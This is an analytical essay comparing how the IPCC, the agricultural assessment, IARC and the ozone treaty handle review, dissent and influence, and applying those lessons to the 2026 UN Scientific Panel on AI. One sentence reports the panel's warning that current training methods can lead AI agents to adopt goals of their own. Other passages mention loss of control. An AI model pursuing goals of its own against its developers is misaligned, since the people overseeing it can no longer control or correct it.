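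The total was 78,007 comments, or about 333 for each of the 234 authors. Many comments concern a missing reference or an unclear label on a chart. The authors have to reply in writing and give a reason if they refuse a suggestion. Each chapter also has at least two review editors, who did not write it, to check that the authors have taken the comments seriously. The IPCC publishes the comments and replies once the report is out, so anyone who suspects that a chapter ignored an objection can look it up.

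Governments then approve the summary. In 2021 they met for two weeks, online because of the pandemic. The chair puts each sentence on a screen, and if a delegation objects, the meeting discusses it or sends it to a smaller group to find wording everyone can accept. The authors attend and can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without going through them line by line, so they most closely scrutinize the summary, the few dozen pages that politicians are most likely to read.

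### What governments add and what they take out

A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily call it biased afterwards. In 2021 the IPCC called human influence on the climate "unequivocal" with the consent of its member governments, including Saudi Arabia and other large oil exporters. Delegates who dispute that finding in later negotiations are contradicting what their own governments approved.

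A government can still distance itself from an approved text, but it has to do so in public and explain why its delegates did not block it. In October 2018 the United States allowed the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming to be approved, but declared that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

The drawback of that commitment became clear in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the summary of a report on cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, protested in an open letter that governments had removed almost 75% of the text summarising his chapter. Any passage that made even one government uncomfortable was cut. He suggested that "Summary by Policymakers" would be a better name for the result. Governments also removed charts that sorted countries' emissions by national income,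 which some developing countries feared would be used against them in the climate talks. Many of the delegates in Berlin were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement.

The deleted material remained elsewhere in the report, so the IPCC did not suppress it. But few ministers read the chapters, and a finding that appears only there has much less influence.

The cuts in Berlin removed material on who emits what and how well treaties work, but not the physics. This weakens the case for having governments approve an AI assessment line by line, because so much of what matters about AI also concerns who does what and how well agreements work. In its summary, the UN Panel tells governments that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, and that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture". It is hard to imagine American and Chinese delegates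 approving both statements after a week of negotiation.

Bengio gave the IPCC's experience as a reason for keeping governments away from the text. At the launch on 1 July 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, a reporter pointed out that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without getting governments to stop it, and asked whether a panel that could not make recommendations would do any better. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the truth. He said people who had seen the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary had advised the panel to separate the science from the policy.

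What happened in Berlin supports his answer, but the answer is incomplete, because the IPCC does not make recommendations either. The difference is that governments have to endorse the IPCC's scientific findings but not the UN Panel's. The UN Panel therefore avoids wrangling with governments over the text, but it also loses their commitment to the findings.

### The glacier error

In its 2007 report on the impacts of climate change, the IPCC wrote that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. This was wrong because the larger glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt nearly that fast. The IPCC had taken the date from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* article about an Indian glaciologist's work.

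The claim got through both rounds of review. The Japanese government asked how certain it was, and the authors replied that they had made appropriate revisions, but the date stayed in. The IPCC had enough reviewers, and at least one had asked the right question, but nobody made sure that the authors answered it. Line-by-line approval did not help either, because it applies only to the summary and the claim was in the chapter on Asia.

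The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010, after the error had become a public scandal. Two months later the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national academies of science, to examine the panel's procedures. A committee led by Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, reported that August.

The committee judged the process successful overall but wanted review editors to have more authority. It also noticed that authors were spending much of their time on trivial comments. It proposed that the editors pick out the most important issues and that authors answer those in full, reply briefly to lesser points and skip purely editorial ones. This seems right, because authors who must answer every comment can easily give a serious objection the same quick reply as a punctuation correction.

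The committee also asked for a policy on conflicts of interest, a small executive committee that could act between the big meetings, and shorter terms for the IPCC's leaders. In 2011 governments adopted the conflict-of-interest policy, created the executive committee and set up the formal procedure for correcting errors.

The glacier claim did this damage even though it was one sentence in a very long report and the main findings on warming did not depend on it. The UN Panel could face similar trouble. Its executive summary misreports faster data collection in chemistry laboratories as faster discovery of materials, an error that a chemist reviewing the draft would probably have caught. This error is also more prominent than the glacier claim, which appeared in a chapter.

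### The agricultural assessment

The best-known case of governments and companies withdrawing their support is the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), which finished in 2008. The World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization started it to find out how farming research could reduce hunger and poverty. Its governing board was unusually open and included companies, farmers' and consumers' groups and environmental organisations as well as governments.

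Monsanto and Syngenta, which sold genetically modified seeds, pulled out before the assessment was finished. Their trade association, CropLife International, complained that the drafts did not reflect the industry's views. The assessment gave only lukewarm support to genetically modified crops. It reported that yields had risen by 10% to 33% in some places and fallen in others, and it gave much more attention to small farmers, local knowledge and ecological methods than to biotechnology. It also expressed doubt that opening up trade would help the poorest farmers.

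Governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008 to approve the summaries. Fifty-eight countries approved the main one, while Australia, Canada and the United States recorded reservations. All three are large agricultural exporters, and Canada and the United States were among the biggest growers of genetically modified crops. Their objections were politer than an outright rejection. Canada called the work a valuable contribution but thought some assertions needed more balanced and objective analysis. The United States said it could not give "unqualified endorsement".

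The reservations showed everyone which governments had doubts. They also made the report easy for those governments to ignore, and it never gained anything like the IPCC's standing.

A company cannot formally withdraw from the UN Panel on AI, because its employees serve as individuals, and governments are not asked to approve the text. *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the General Assembly appointed the members over American objections, but the Assembly does not vote on what they write. This protects the panel from a dispute like the one in Johannesburg, but it also means that a government that dislikes the report never has to identify the sentence it objects to. In its short statement on the IAASTD, Canada at least made an argument that the authors could answer.

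### The Safety Report leaves it to the chair

The *International AI Safety Report* is reviewed but does not go through an approval step. The government nominees on its advisory panel comment on the drafts, as do companies and other outside experts, but Bengio and the writers have the final say. Under the report's procedures, they are to look for consensus and acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees. If the people involved still disagree, the writers can note the dissenting views in the report.

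The governments that "backed" the 2026 edition of this report, China among them, each nominated someone to comment on drafts, but none of them approved the result. The absence of the United States from the list therefore matters less than an American refusal to approve an IPCC summary would. It deprived the writers of one official adviser, but it also showed that the government of the country where most of the leading developers are based did not want to be listed as a backer.

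The arrangement resists pressure well because no single government or company can force a deletion like the one in Berlin. But it depends entirely on the chair's judgement, which outsiders have little means of checking. Publishing the comments and replies, as the IPCC does, would largely fix this without giving anyone a veto. It would also show whether the AI companies that reviewed the draft had asked for changes they should not have got.

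### How the UN Panel wrote its report

The UN Scientific Panel on AI produced the Preliminary Report in the three months after its first meeting. The members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Ressa told the press at the launch that they had written the report in only about a month and a half, using figures through May.

Bengio explained the method to the General Assembly in June, according to UN Transcripts. The seven working groups each drafted material on their own theme, and any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. Volunteers kept each group on schedule but had no extra say in its decisions. The whole panel met weekly, and most members had two or three meetings a week on top of their regular jobs. At the in-person meeting in Madrid in April, members formed a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working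 group, to make urgent decisions about the text.

Three people from the United Nations University helped the panel with editing and drafting, and the panel lists nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the UN human rights office. The drafting staff answered to the panel on substance and to the university on administration. Governments had wanted UN staff to handle only logistics, so this was more help than they intended, but the panel's 40 busy members could hardly have finished in time without it.

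The panel mentions no outside review in its account of the process. It presents the Preliminary Report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which would put the consultation after publication. In effect, the members reviewed each other's work. They come from enough countries and disciplines to catch many mistakes, but colleagues trying to finish a report together on a close deadline may not press every point.

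An outside reviewer might have questioned some of the references. In a box on open-source AI, the panel lists GigaChat, a model from the Russian bank Sberbank, and cites the bank's own announcement. The reference list also includes a trade-magazine article reporting high accuracy for a health assistant built on GigaChat. Andrei Neznamov, a panel member, works for Sberbank. Nothing suggests that he added these references, and a list of the world's open models would seem incomplete without a Russian one. But an IPCC reviewer would probably have asked whether anyone independent had tested the health assistant, and the authors would have had to reply.

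### Rules for settling a disagreement

The panel also had to write its own rules of procedure, whereas an assembly of all member governments writes those of the IPCC and IPBES. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments settled for a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles.

The EU asked how the UN Scientific Panel on AI decides genuine scientific disagreements and how it would reflect them in the report. Ressa told the Assembly in June that any member can challenge wording, add evidence or register that they cannot support a formulation, and that such dissent "stays visible". She did not explain what happens after a member objects, such as whether one objection, or ten, can block a sentence. The panel's FAQ does not explain this either.

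The threshold matters a great deal in a group this size. Suppose that each of the 40 members has a 2% chance of objecting to any given sentence, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is

0.98^40 ≈ 0.45.

If one objection were enough to remove a sentence, the panel would lose more than half of its text, even though each member agreed with 98% of it. That calculation assumes members object independently. The actual loss would be smaller, because people from the same field tend to object to the same sentences. Even so, a panel that requires unanimity will write a very different report from one that requires a majority, and governments should know which rule the panel used.

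The panel's disclaimer suggests a looser standard than unanimity. It describes the report as a "broad consensus" and explains that no member is expected to endorse every point. It also calls the members' agreement broad "but not unilateral", where they presumably meant "unanimous", a small slip but one that falls in the sentence defining how far they agree.

At the launch, Ressa said that everything in the report had met a high standard and that it was "the minimum we all agree on". Under the disclaimer, however, no member has to endorse every point, so members may disagree on some of them. The disclaimer is the better guide for a delegate because the whole panel published it.

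The report is better described as the middle of the panel's views than as the least that anyone should worry about. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists who have to agree move towards the centre, not towards the most alarming claim. Compromise does tend to remove the most frightening claims, as Bommasani feared, but it also removes the most reassuring ones. A member who thought the dangers of AI agents were exaggerated would have had to compromise too.

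### Criticism of the wording

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published a week after the report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) accused the panel of playing down its disagreements. The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, and they expected the report to show where 40 experts from different fields had disagreed.

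The criticism is fair, although the panel does report disagreement in the research, such as conflicting studies of jobs and very different forecasts of productivity. It rarely shows disagreement among its own members, so a government can learn that economists are divided, but not whether the panel is divided in the same way or mostly agrees with one side.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own products, but bases many of its own claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or people close to them. One of their examples, the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can finish, is weaker than the rest because the estimate comes from METR, a non-profit. But they are right that the panel should explain how it allows for the source of its evidence, and a reviewer would have asked for that explanation in the first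 round.

Their third complaint is that the panel dwells on the failings of largely untested governance frameworks when it could have built on rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI. They fear this will encourage governments to improvise, and cite an American export-control order in June 2026 that made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. But the order came before the report, so the report cannot have encouraged it. The panel also wrote, correctly, that there is little evidence on whether existing laws work, and did not call them useless. Still, if governments had been able to comment on a draft, European and Chinese officials would surely have asked for a fuller account of their own laws, which would have improved the report.

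Salvaggio makes the most detailed criticism of the wording, arguing that the UN Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. He points to the loss of "human-defined objectives" and of the word "designed". The OECD dropped "designed" in 2023 and the EU restored it in its AI Act in 2024, but the panel left it out again. He also objects to the panel's description of systems that "learn from experience represented by data", saying that treating data as experience makes a product sound like a creature.

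The panel's next sentence also supports Salvaggio's point. It mentions people, but only as the source of the "human cultural traces", such as texts, images and code, that models learn from. It still leaves out the companies that chose this material, trained a model on it and put the model on sale.

At the launch, two weeks before Salvaggio's article, Bengio said that the technology "is not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under rules and incentives that societies can change. This is the nearest thing to a reply. In September the UN Scientific Panel on AI also warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, which traces that behaviour to the people who train them. So the panel does not seem to believe what Salvaggio thinks its definition implies. That makes the omission easier to fix, but it still needs fixing because officials who draft laws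 tend to copy definitions, not remarks at press conferences. The wording "systems that people design and train to" would mostly fix it.

At the June briefing, the delegate of the Holy See told the co-chairs that technology reflects the priorities of "those who design, finance, regulate, and use it". The report came out 12 days later, which left little time for rewriting, and its definition mentioned none of these people. If the delegates had seen a draft in May, one of them might have noticed the omission. This is the strongest case for letting governments comment on the panel's drafts, which would not require letting them approve anything.

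### How to record dissent

Assessments have found several ways to publish a text that not everyone agrees with.

| Body | Whose dissent | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments | In the report if the dispute is scientific, in the record of the meeting if it concerns policy or procedure |
| IAASTD | Governments | In a list of reservations published with the report |
| IARC | Members of the expert group | Beside the finding, with the reasons and the degree of support |
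| International AI Safety Report | People involved in the report | In a note, if differences persist |
| UN Panel | Members | In a general disclaimer |

The general disclaimer is the least useful of these. It protects members, who can tell a colleague or an employer that they never agreed with a particular line, but it doesn't help the reader because it casts the same faint doubt on every sentence, from the number of people who use chatbots to the chance of catastrophe.

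A list of governments' reservations is more informative, but it mostly shows which governments dislike the conclusions. Most people could have guessed without an annex that countries exporting genetically modified crops would be unhappy with a report that was unenthusiastic about those crops.

The practice of IARC, the cancer agency, would suit the UN Panel best. Its experts try to agree on how to classify a substance, and if they cannot, the majority decides. When they differ significantly over the science, the agency publishes the alternative interpretation, the reasons for it and an indication of how many members support it. In 2015, for example, it reported that a majority of the group had found the evidence on processed meat sufficient, so readers could tell that some experts were not convinced on that question.

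A government that wants to do nothing could use a published dissent as an excuse. If three members of the UN Panel doubted that AI agents pose a serious danger, the government could quote them. Without a published dissent, it could still quote three sceptical professors from outside the panel. A recorded dissent at least includes a count, so everyone would know that the other 37 members disagreed.

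Members might also attach dissents to dozens of sentences to please an employer or show their independence, which would make the report unreadable. The panel could limit this by accepting a dissent only if it concerns a finding in the executive summary, gives a reason and cites the evidence. These conditions would probably deter members who merely dislike a phrase.

Publishing dissenting views would not take long. Ressa says that members can already register that they cannot support a particular wording, so the panel should know which sentences drew objections and why. The panel released its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, as an "advance unedited version", and could add any dissenting views to the final version.

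## How an assessment reaches UN decisions

What happens to an assessment after publication depends mostly on what governments have already agreed to do with it. Members of the ozone treaty must review their controls against the latest science, and can tighten many of them within months. Members of the climate convention argued at one conference over whether to "welcome" a report they had requested. For AI, governments have agreed to hear a presentation once a year.

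### Ozone: a treaty that has to use the science

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to review their controls at least every four years, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each review, so governments have the panels' assessments when they are required to discuss the controls.

The parties can then adjust the controls on a chemical already on the treaty's lists, for example by bringing forward the date by which countries must stop making it. If they fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes a majority of both the developing countries and the others. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN formally notifies them. Adding a new chemical to the lists takes an amendment, which binds only the countries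 that ratify it.

The parties used both methods in London in June 1990. The original treaty had required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. After the first round of assessments, the parties decided that these countries should stop using them by 2000. That adjustment took effect in March 1991. The amendment they adopted at the same meeting, which added other chemicals, took effect only in August 1992. Later in 1992 they moved the CFC deadline to 1996.

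Governments gave the treaty this unusual power because its scope was narrow. It covered a list of chemicals that few companies made, substitutes were being developed, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries with the cost. AI has no such list, and experts have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. The EU's AI Act has something like an adjustment procedure. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and lets the European Commission change that threshold without a new law. But the EU's members had already given the Commission powers of this kind in other fields, and nobody at the UN has comparable powers over AI.

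### Climate: a fight over one verb

The Paris climate conference of December 2015 invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and how to stay within that limit. Small island states had pushed for the limit in the Paris Agreement, and governments included it before the IPCC had studied it in detail. The IPCC reported that staying within it would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

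Governments met in Katowice, Poland, two months after approving the summary. Most wanted to "welcome" the report, but Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States would agree only to "note" it. Members of the climate convention have never agreed on rules for voting, so they decide by consensus, and four countries were enough to block the word "welcome". The conference instead welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it.

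The refusal to welcome the report did less harm than one might expect. Britain's governments had already asked their official climate advisers to reconsider the national target in light of the report, and in 2019 Britain made net zero by 2050 a legal requirement. At Glasgow in 2021, the conference that had refused to welcome the report recognised that a 45% cut in emissions by 2030 was necessary to limit warming to 1.5°C.

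The weakness of the climate route is that each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement, so even a finding that every government accepts does not tighten any target. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024.

### The weapons report of 1969

In December 1968 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, U Thant, for an expert report on chemical and biological weapons and the effects of using them. Fourteen experts from countries on both sides of the Cold War wrote it in about six months and agreed on it unanimously. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, but the timing alone does not show that the report led to the treaty.

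The dates partly support this. U Thant issued the report on 1 July 1969, and nine days later Britain presented a draft treaty banning biological weapons. In November President Nixon renounced such weapons for the United States. But Britain had suggested a treaty in August 1968, before the Assembly asked for a report, and Nixon's officials began the review that led to his decision in May 1969, before the experts finished. The treaty's preamble does not mention the report.

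The report most clearly influenced an Assembly resolution of December 1969. The experts had defined chemical agents of warfare as substances, "whether gaseous, liquid or solid", that might be used for their direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants. The Assembly used almost the same words when it declared that the 1925 Geneva Protocol forbids the use of all such agents in war. The resolution passed by 80 votes to 3. The United States, which was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, voted against it. An assessment's definitions can have more influence than its findings, which is a good reason to take Salvaggio's complaint about the UN Panel's definition of AI seriously.

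The report also covered chemical weapons, but a treaty banning those did not open for signature until 1993. The gap of two decades probably arose because generals thought chemical weapons useful but had doubts about biological ones, and because a ban on chemical weapons needed inspections, which governments took years to accept. The science can hardly explain the gap, since the same experts had described both kinds of weapon.

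The 1969 report's separation of findings from recommendations would suit AI, because governments that dislike a proposal can blame the Secretary-General rather than the scientists. The experts described what the weapons do and left the recommendations to U Thant, then Secretary-General, who used his foreword to urge governments to ban production of the weapons. António Guterres did something similar when the UN Panel presented its report in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that he proposed a child safety pledge and called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030.

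### From an advisory body to a resolution

The UN's own work on an AI assessment began with the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body, which had 39 members. Its interim report of December 2023 listed the jobs that international institutions should do for AI, and put regular expert assessment first, with the IPCC as a model. Its final report, in September 2024, proposed a scientific panel that would publish a report every year and a digest every quarter, and a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year. The body considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one for the time being.

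Governments accepted the two milder ideas, the panel and the dialogue, which IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* traces to the Advisory Body. They included both in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. The Advisory Body had published its final report only three days earlier, so its interim report probably influenced the negotiators more. The Compact is an annex to an Assembly resolution, not a treaty.

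Governments spent the first eight months of 2025 deciding how the panel and the dialogue would work. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* lists six texts that Costa Rica and Spain put forward before the final one. The later drafts strengthened the limit on military AI and weakened the political follow-up.

| Text | Military AI | What should follow from the Dialogue |
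|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2025 | "Non-military" describes only the Compact | A chapter on AI governance in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| 24 June | The resolution does not touch military AI | An Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| 17 July | The panel's and the Dialogue's activities are limited too | A negotiated declaration |
| 26 August (adopted) | As in July | Consultations on "common understandings" |

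The proposal for an Assembly resolution on AI governance "proved to be a contentious point", according to CADE. A resolution would not have been binding either, but governments would have had to negotiate it word by word and vote on it if they failed to agree, whereas "common understandings" can be as vague as needed to reach agreement in the consultations.

### How the military limit hardened

In the UN General Assembly draft of 4 June, the phrase "non-military domain" described only what the Compact covered. Nothing in the draft forbade the panel from studying military AI, so it arguably could have. Under the 24 June draft, the resolution itself did "not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. The panel still had some room to study the subject, since a panel can study subjects that its founding text does not discuss. The 17 July draft removed that room by extending the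 limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and governments kept that wording.

The limit to non-military uses is in the resolution's preamble, which normally gives background rather than instructions. A determined panel might have tested the limit, but this one has not. When Russia insisted at the June 2026 briefing that the panel's work should concern purely non-military uses, Bengio replied that avoiding military applications was "clearly in our mandate", according to UN Transcripts.

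The drafts do not show which governments asked for the change, but such exclusions are common. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out national defence. Armed forces rarely want outside experts examining their technology, and the exclusion probably made it easier for the Assembly to adopt the resolution without a vote.

The exclusion of military uses is hard to apply because an army and a criminal can use the same model. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel would still cover criminals, terrorists and other groups outside governments. So the panel can assess an AI agent that finds flaws in a power company's software if a gang might use it, but is supposed to stop if the attacker is an army. The evidence on what the agent can do is the same in both cases. Governments will learn much about military risks from the panel's work on cybersecurity,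 but they will have to draw the conclusions themselves.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in a separate UN forum in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on inhumane weapons, but no standing scientific panel serves those talks. In 1968 the General Assembly wanted expert advice on weapons in particular, but when it created a much larger expert body in 2025, it told that body to leave weapons out.

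### What the resolution requires

The UN General Assembly resolution puts nearly all the duties on the scientists. The panel must produce one summary report a year and present it at the Global Dialogue, and it may add thematic briefs. Its co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. Governments must meet at the Dialogue for up to two days a year, but the resolution does not require them to respond to anything they hear there.

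At the first update, on 19 June 2026, many governments wanted recommendations as well as an assessment. The developing countries' bloc asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Kenya and the Philippines also asked for recommendations, and China hoped for practical ones. India, however, warned the panel against prescribing policy. Bengio told the governments that the panel makes no recommendations, and that the Dialogue was the place for them to apply their own values and preferences to the evidence.

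The bloc also asked how the panel's work would feed into UN negotiations. The co-chairs had no real answer beyond the Dialogue, which is understandable because only governments can create a route into those negotiations.

At the meeting, Bengio said in reply to the EU that each member could review the whole text once drafting was finished and either sign off or refuse. The report would have recorded any refusal at its end, but nobody refused. He added that no single member could veto what most of the panel thought. This partly explains what happens when members disagree, though he did not say how large a majority a sentence needed.

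The EU also suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, from education to malicious use by non-state groups. Under the ozone treaty, the parties can instruct their technical panel to answer a question and report by a given date. The Assembly gave itself no such right over the UN Panel. This protects the panel from governments that might overload it with requests or steer it away from awkward subjects. But a group of small countries with an urgent question can only suggest that the panel address it.

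Under the resolution, the Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact, at a session that opens in September 2027. The panel members' three-year terms run until early 2029, so they will write their 2027 report knowing that governments may decide the panel's future a few months later. This gives them some incentive to avoid offending anyone powerful.

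### What the Geneva meeting did with the report

Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the attendance as more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers.

The panel had one hour to present on the first morning, between the opening ceremony and two hours of speeches by senior officials, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The speeches continued on the second afternoon. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day, the chair resumes the previous day's list of speakers and calls on Germany's digital minister. Ministers travel with prepared statements, and a report published five days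 earlier could not have changed many of those statements. South Korea had asked at the June briefing to see the report before the meeting, and Pakistan had asked to be told early what it would cover, so that delegates could prepare.

Governments also arrived with different priorities from other groups. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. The panel's report covers both, but a minister seeking computing power and training will not dwell on the chapter about loss of control.

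The Dialogue did not adopt, endorse or reject the report. Its only written result was a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which came out in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four points on which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
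- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can benefit.
- Human rights, and above all the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Very few governments would disagree with any of this. The points, as the network sets them out, include nothing about AI agents, independent testing or the speed of progress, which are among the panel's most important findings. The line about building capacity as well as access resembles the panel's account of the AI divide, so the report may have contributed to it. But developing countries said much the same at the June briefing, before they could read the report. As with the 1969 report, similar wording is weak evidence of influence when governments already held the view.

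Some reporting made the meeting sound more decisive than it was. Zhang (2026) wrote in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* that the Dialogue had called for a global AI governance system. Guterres had called for one in his opening speech, but the co-chairs concluded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

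Some participants were more encouraging in a private discussion in late July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming the speakers. Several thought that the panel's report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. That would be an achievement, because developing countries mostly experience AI policy as an argument about access. Other participants found the Geneva discussions abstract and could not see clearly what they would lead to.

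The panel's co-chairs have themselves gone beyond description. "We need a coordinated international and democratic approach," Bengio said, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. Ressa told UN News that AI needs a multilateral solution and that the UN is the body to provide it. In *AI explained*, an article for the UN's news service, Dickinson wrote that the report "finds" a need for common standards and stronger international cooperation. All three may be right, but these are recommendations, and a government that already suspects the panel of wanting to regulate AI will quote them.

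### The next meeting

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, appointed in October, are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because they must consult governments and find the "common understandings" that the resolution calls for. These understandings are to be an input to the review of the Compact in September 2027.

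The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, thinks the co-chairs should use the panel's work as a scientific guide for these consultations. The panel would have to publish well before May to make that possible. If the 2027 report also comes out five days before the meeting, the co-chairs will have to work from the 2026 report, which is already out of date on some of the evidence.

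In June, South Korea's delegate wanted the panel to establish where there is a case for global governance and which existing rules already work. Scientists can help with this, because evidence can often show which harms cross borders. A hospital that buys a poor diagnostic tool is mainly a problem for its own country's regulator, but a downloadable model that helps amateurs attack computer networks is a problem for every country, because no single government can withdraw it. A list of harms sorted this way would be more useful to the co-chairs than another statement that AI has opportunities and risks.

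### Who pays for the panel

The Assembly gave the panel no new money. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources", so UN staff fit the work in alongside their other duties. Everything else depends on voluntary contributions from governments, companies, foundations and other donors. The members are unpaid. At the June briefing, Bengio asked for donations so that the members could meet in person again, because he considered their meeting in Madrid vital to finishing the report.

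In *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, published in February, Guterres (2026) urged governments, industry and civil society to contribute to the panel's work. Industry contributions would be awkward for a body that assesses industry's products. Governments seem to have anticipated this, because from the 24 June draft onwards the text says that contributions should be public "in the interest of full transparency". The panel barely meets that standard, because it has named four donors but not disclosed the amounts.

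The secretariat draws on the UN's digital technology office, the ITU and UNESCO. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, UN bodies with overlapping mandates on AI compete for shrinking donor funding, and some lobby governments to strengthen their own position. An agency that wants to run AI training programmes has a reason to favour findings that training is lacking. This is another reason to keep drafting help from UN staff to a minimum.

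Voluntary funding is not unusual for a scientific panel, but it can fall short of spending, as it has at the IPCC. The IPCC's trust fund spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025 and received 3.8 million, according to the IPCC (2026). Its reserves fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million. At that rate they would last less than five years, and the most expensive part of the current cycle is still to come. By November 2026, IPCC authors were worried enough about the shortage to publish an open letter, Berwyn (2026) reports in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*.

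These sums are tiny for governments, and smaller still beside what AI companies spend. The panel would therefore be cheap to rescue, but it could also come to depend heavily on one mid-sized donor. A modest fixed amount from the UN's regular budget would protect the panel's independence better than any disclosure rule. The United States, which pays a large share of that budget and voted against the panel's members, would probably resist.

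### No duty to respond

No treaty obliges any government or company to act on the UN Panel's findings or reply to them. The resolution encourages UN agencies to take the panel's contributions "into consideration" when they help countries build capacity, but it has no comparable provision for governments. The Council of Europe's convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, gives the panel no role. It opened for signature in 2024, before the panel existed.

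Governments would agree much more readily to respond to the panel's findings than to act on them. In Britain, the government must publish a reply each year to its climate advisers' progress report. It can reject their advice, but it has to do so openly. UN members could adopt a weak version of this rule as one of their common understandings in 2027. Each government would state within six months which of the panel's main findings it accepts and what, if anything, it plans to do about them. Small countries could save work by replying jointly through their regional groups.

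This would also recover part of what the UN lost when it decided that governments would not approve the text. A government that had accepted in writing that developers cannot yet reliably control advanced agents would find it harder to deny this in a later negotiation. Some governments would ignore the request or reply with platitudes, but that would at least be visible.

### Summits, bilateral talks and the G20

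Governments also negotiate over AI in forums outside the UN. These forums have fewer members, and most have no formal link to a scientific assessment.

| Channel | Who takes part | Assessment it receives | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | All UN members | UN Panel's annual report | Co-chairs' summary |
| AI summits | Governments and companies invited by the host | International AI Safety Report | Declarations and voluntary promises |
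| US-China talks | Two governments | None formally | A dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, if Britain succeeds | None formally | A proposal |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories in July 2026 | None formally | A founding agreement |

After the Bletchley summit, an edition of the International AI Safety Report came out before each of the AI summits in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The most concrete result came in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The interim report had appeared a few days earlier, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such frameworks in 2023, so little of the credit belongs to the report. Summits can move quickly because nobody has to ratify what is agreed, but for the same reason a company can abandon its promise without breaking any law.

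The Safety Report also reaches the UN indirectly. When Britain asked in June how the two assessments would avoid duplicating each other, Ressa told the Assembly that the UN Panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. The Panel can therefore present findings in Geneva under the UN's name that first appeared in a document written for summits. This saves effort, but an error in one report could easily pass into the other.

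The talks between the United States and China matter more for the most advanced systems, because the two countries host about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

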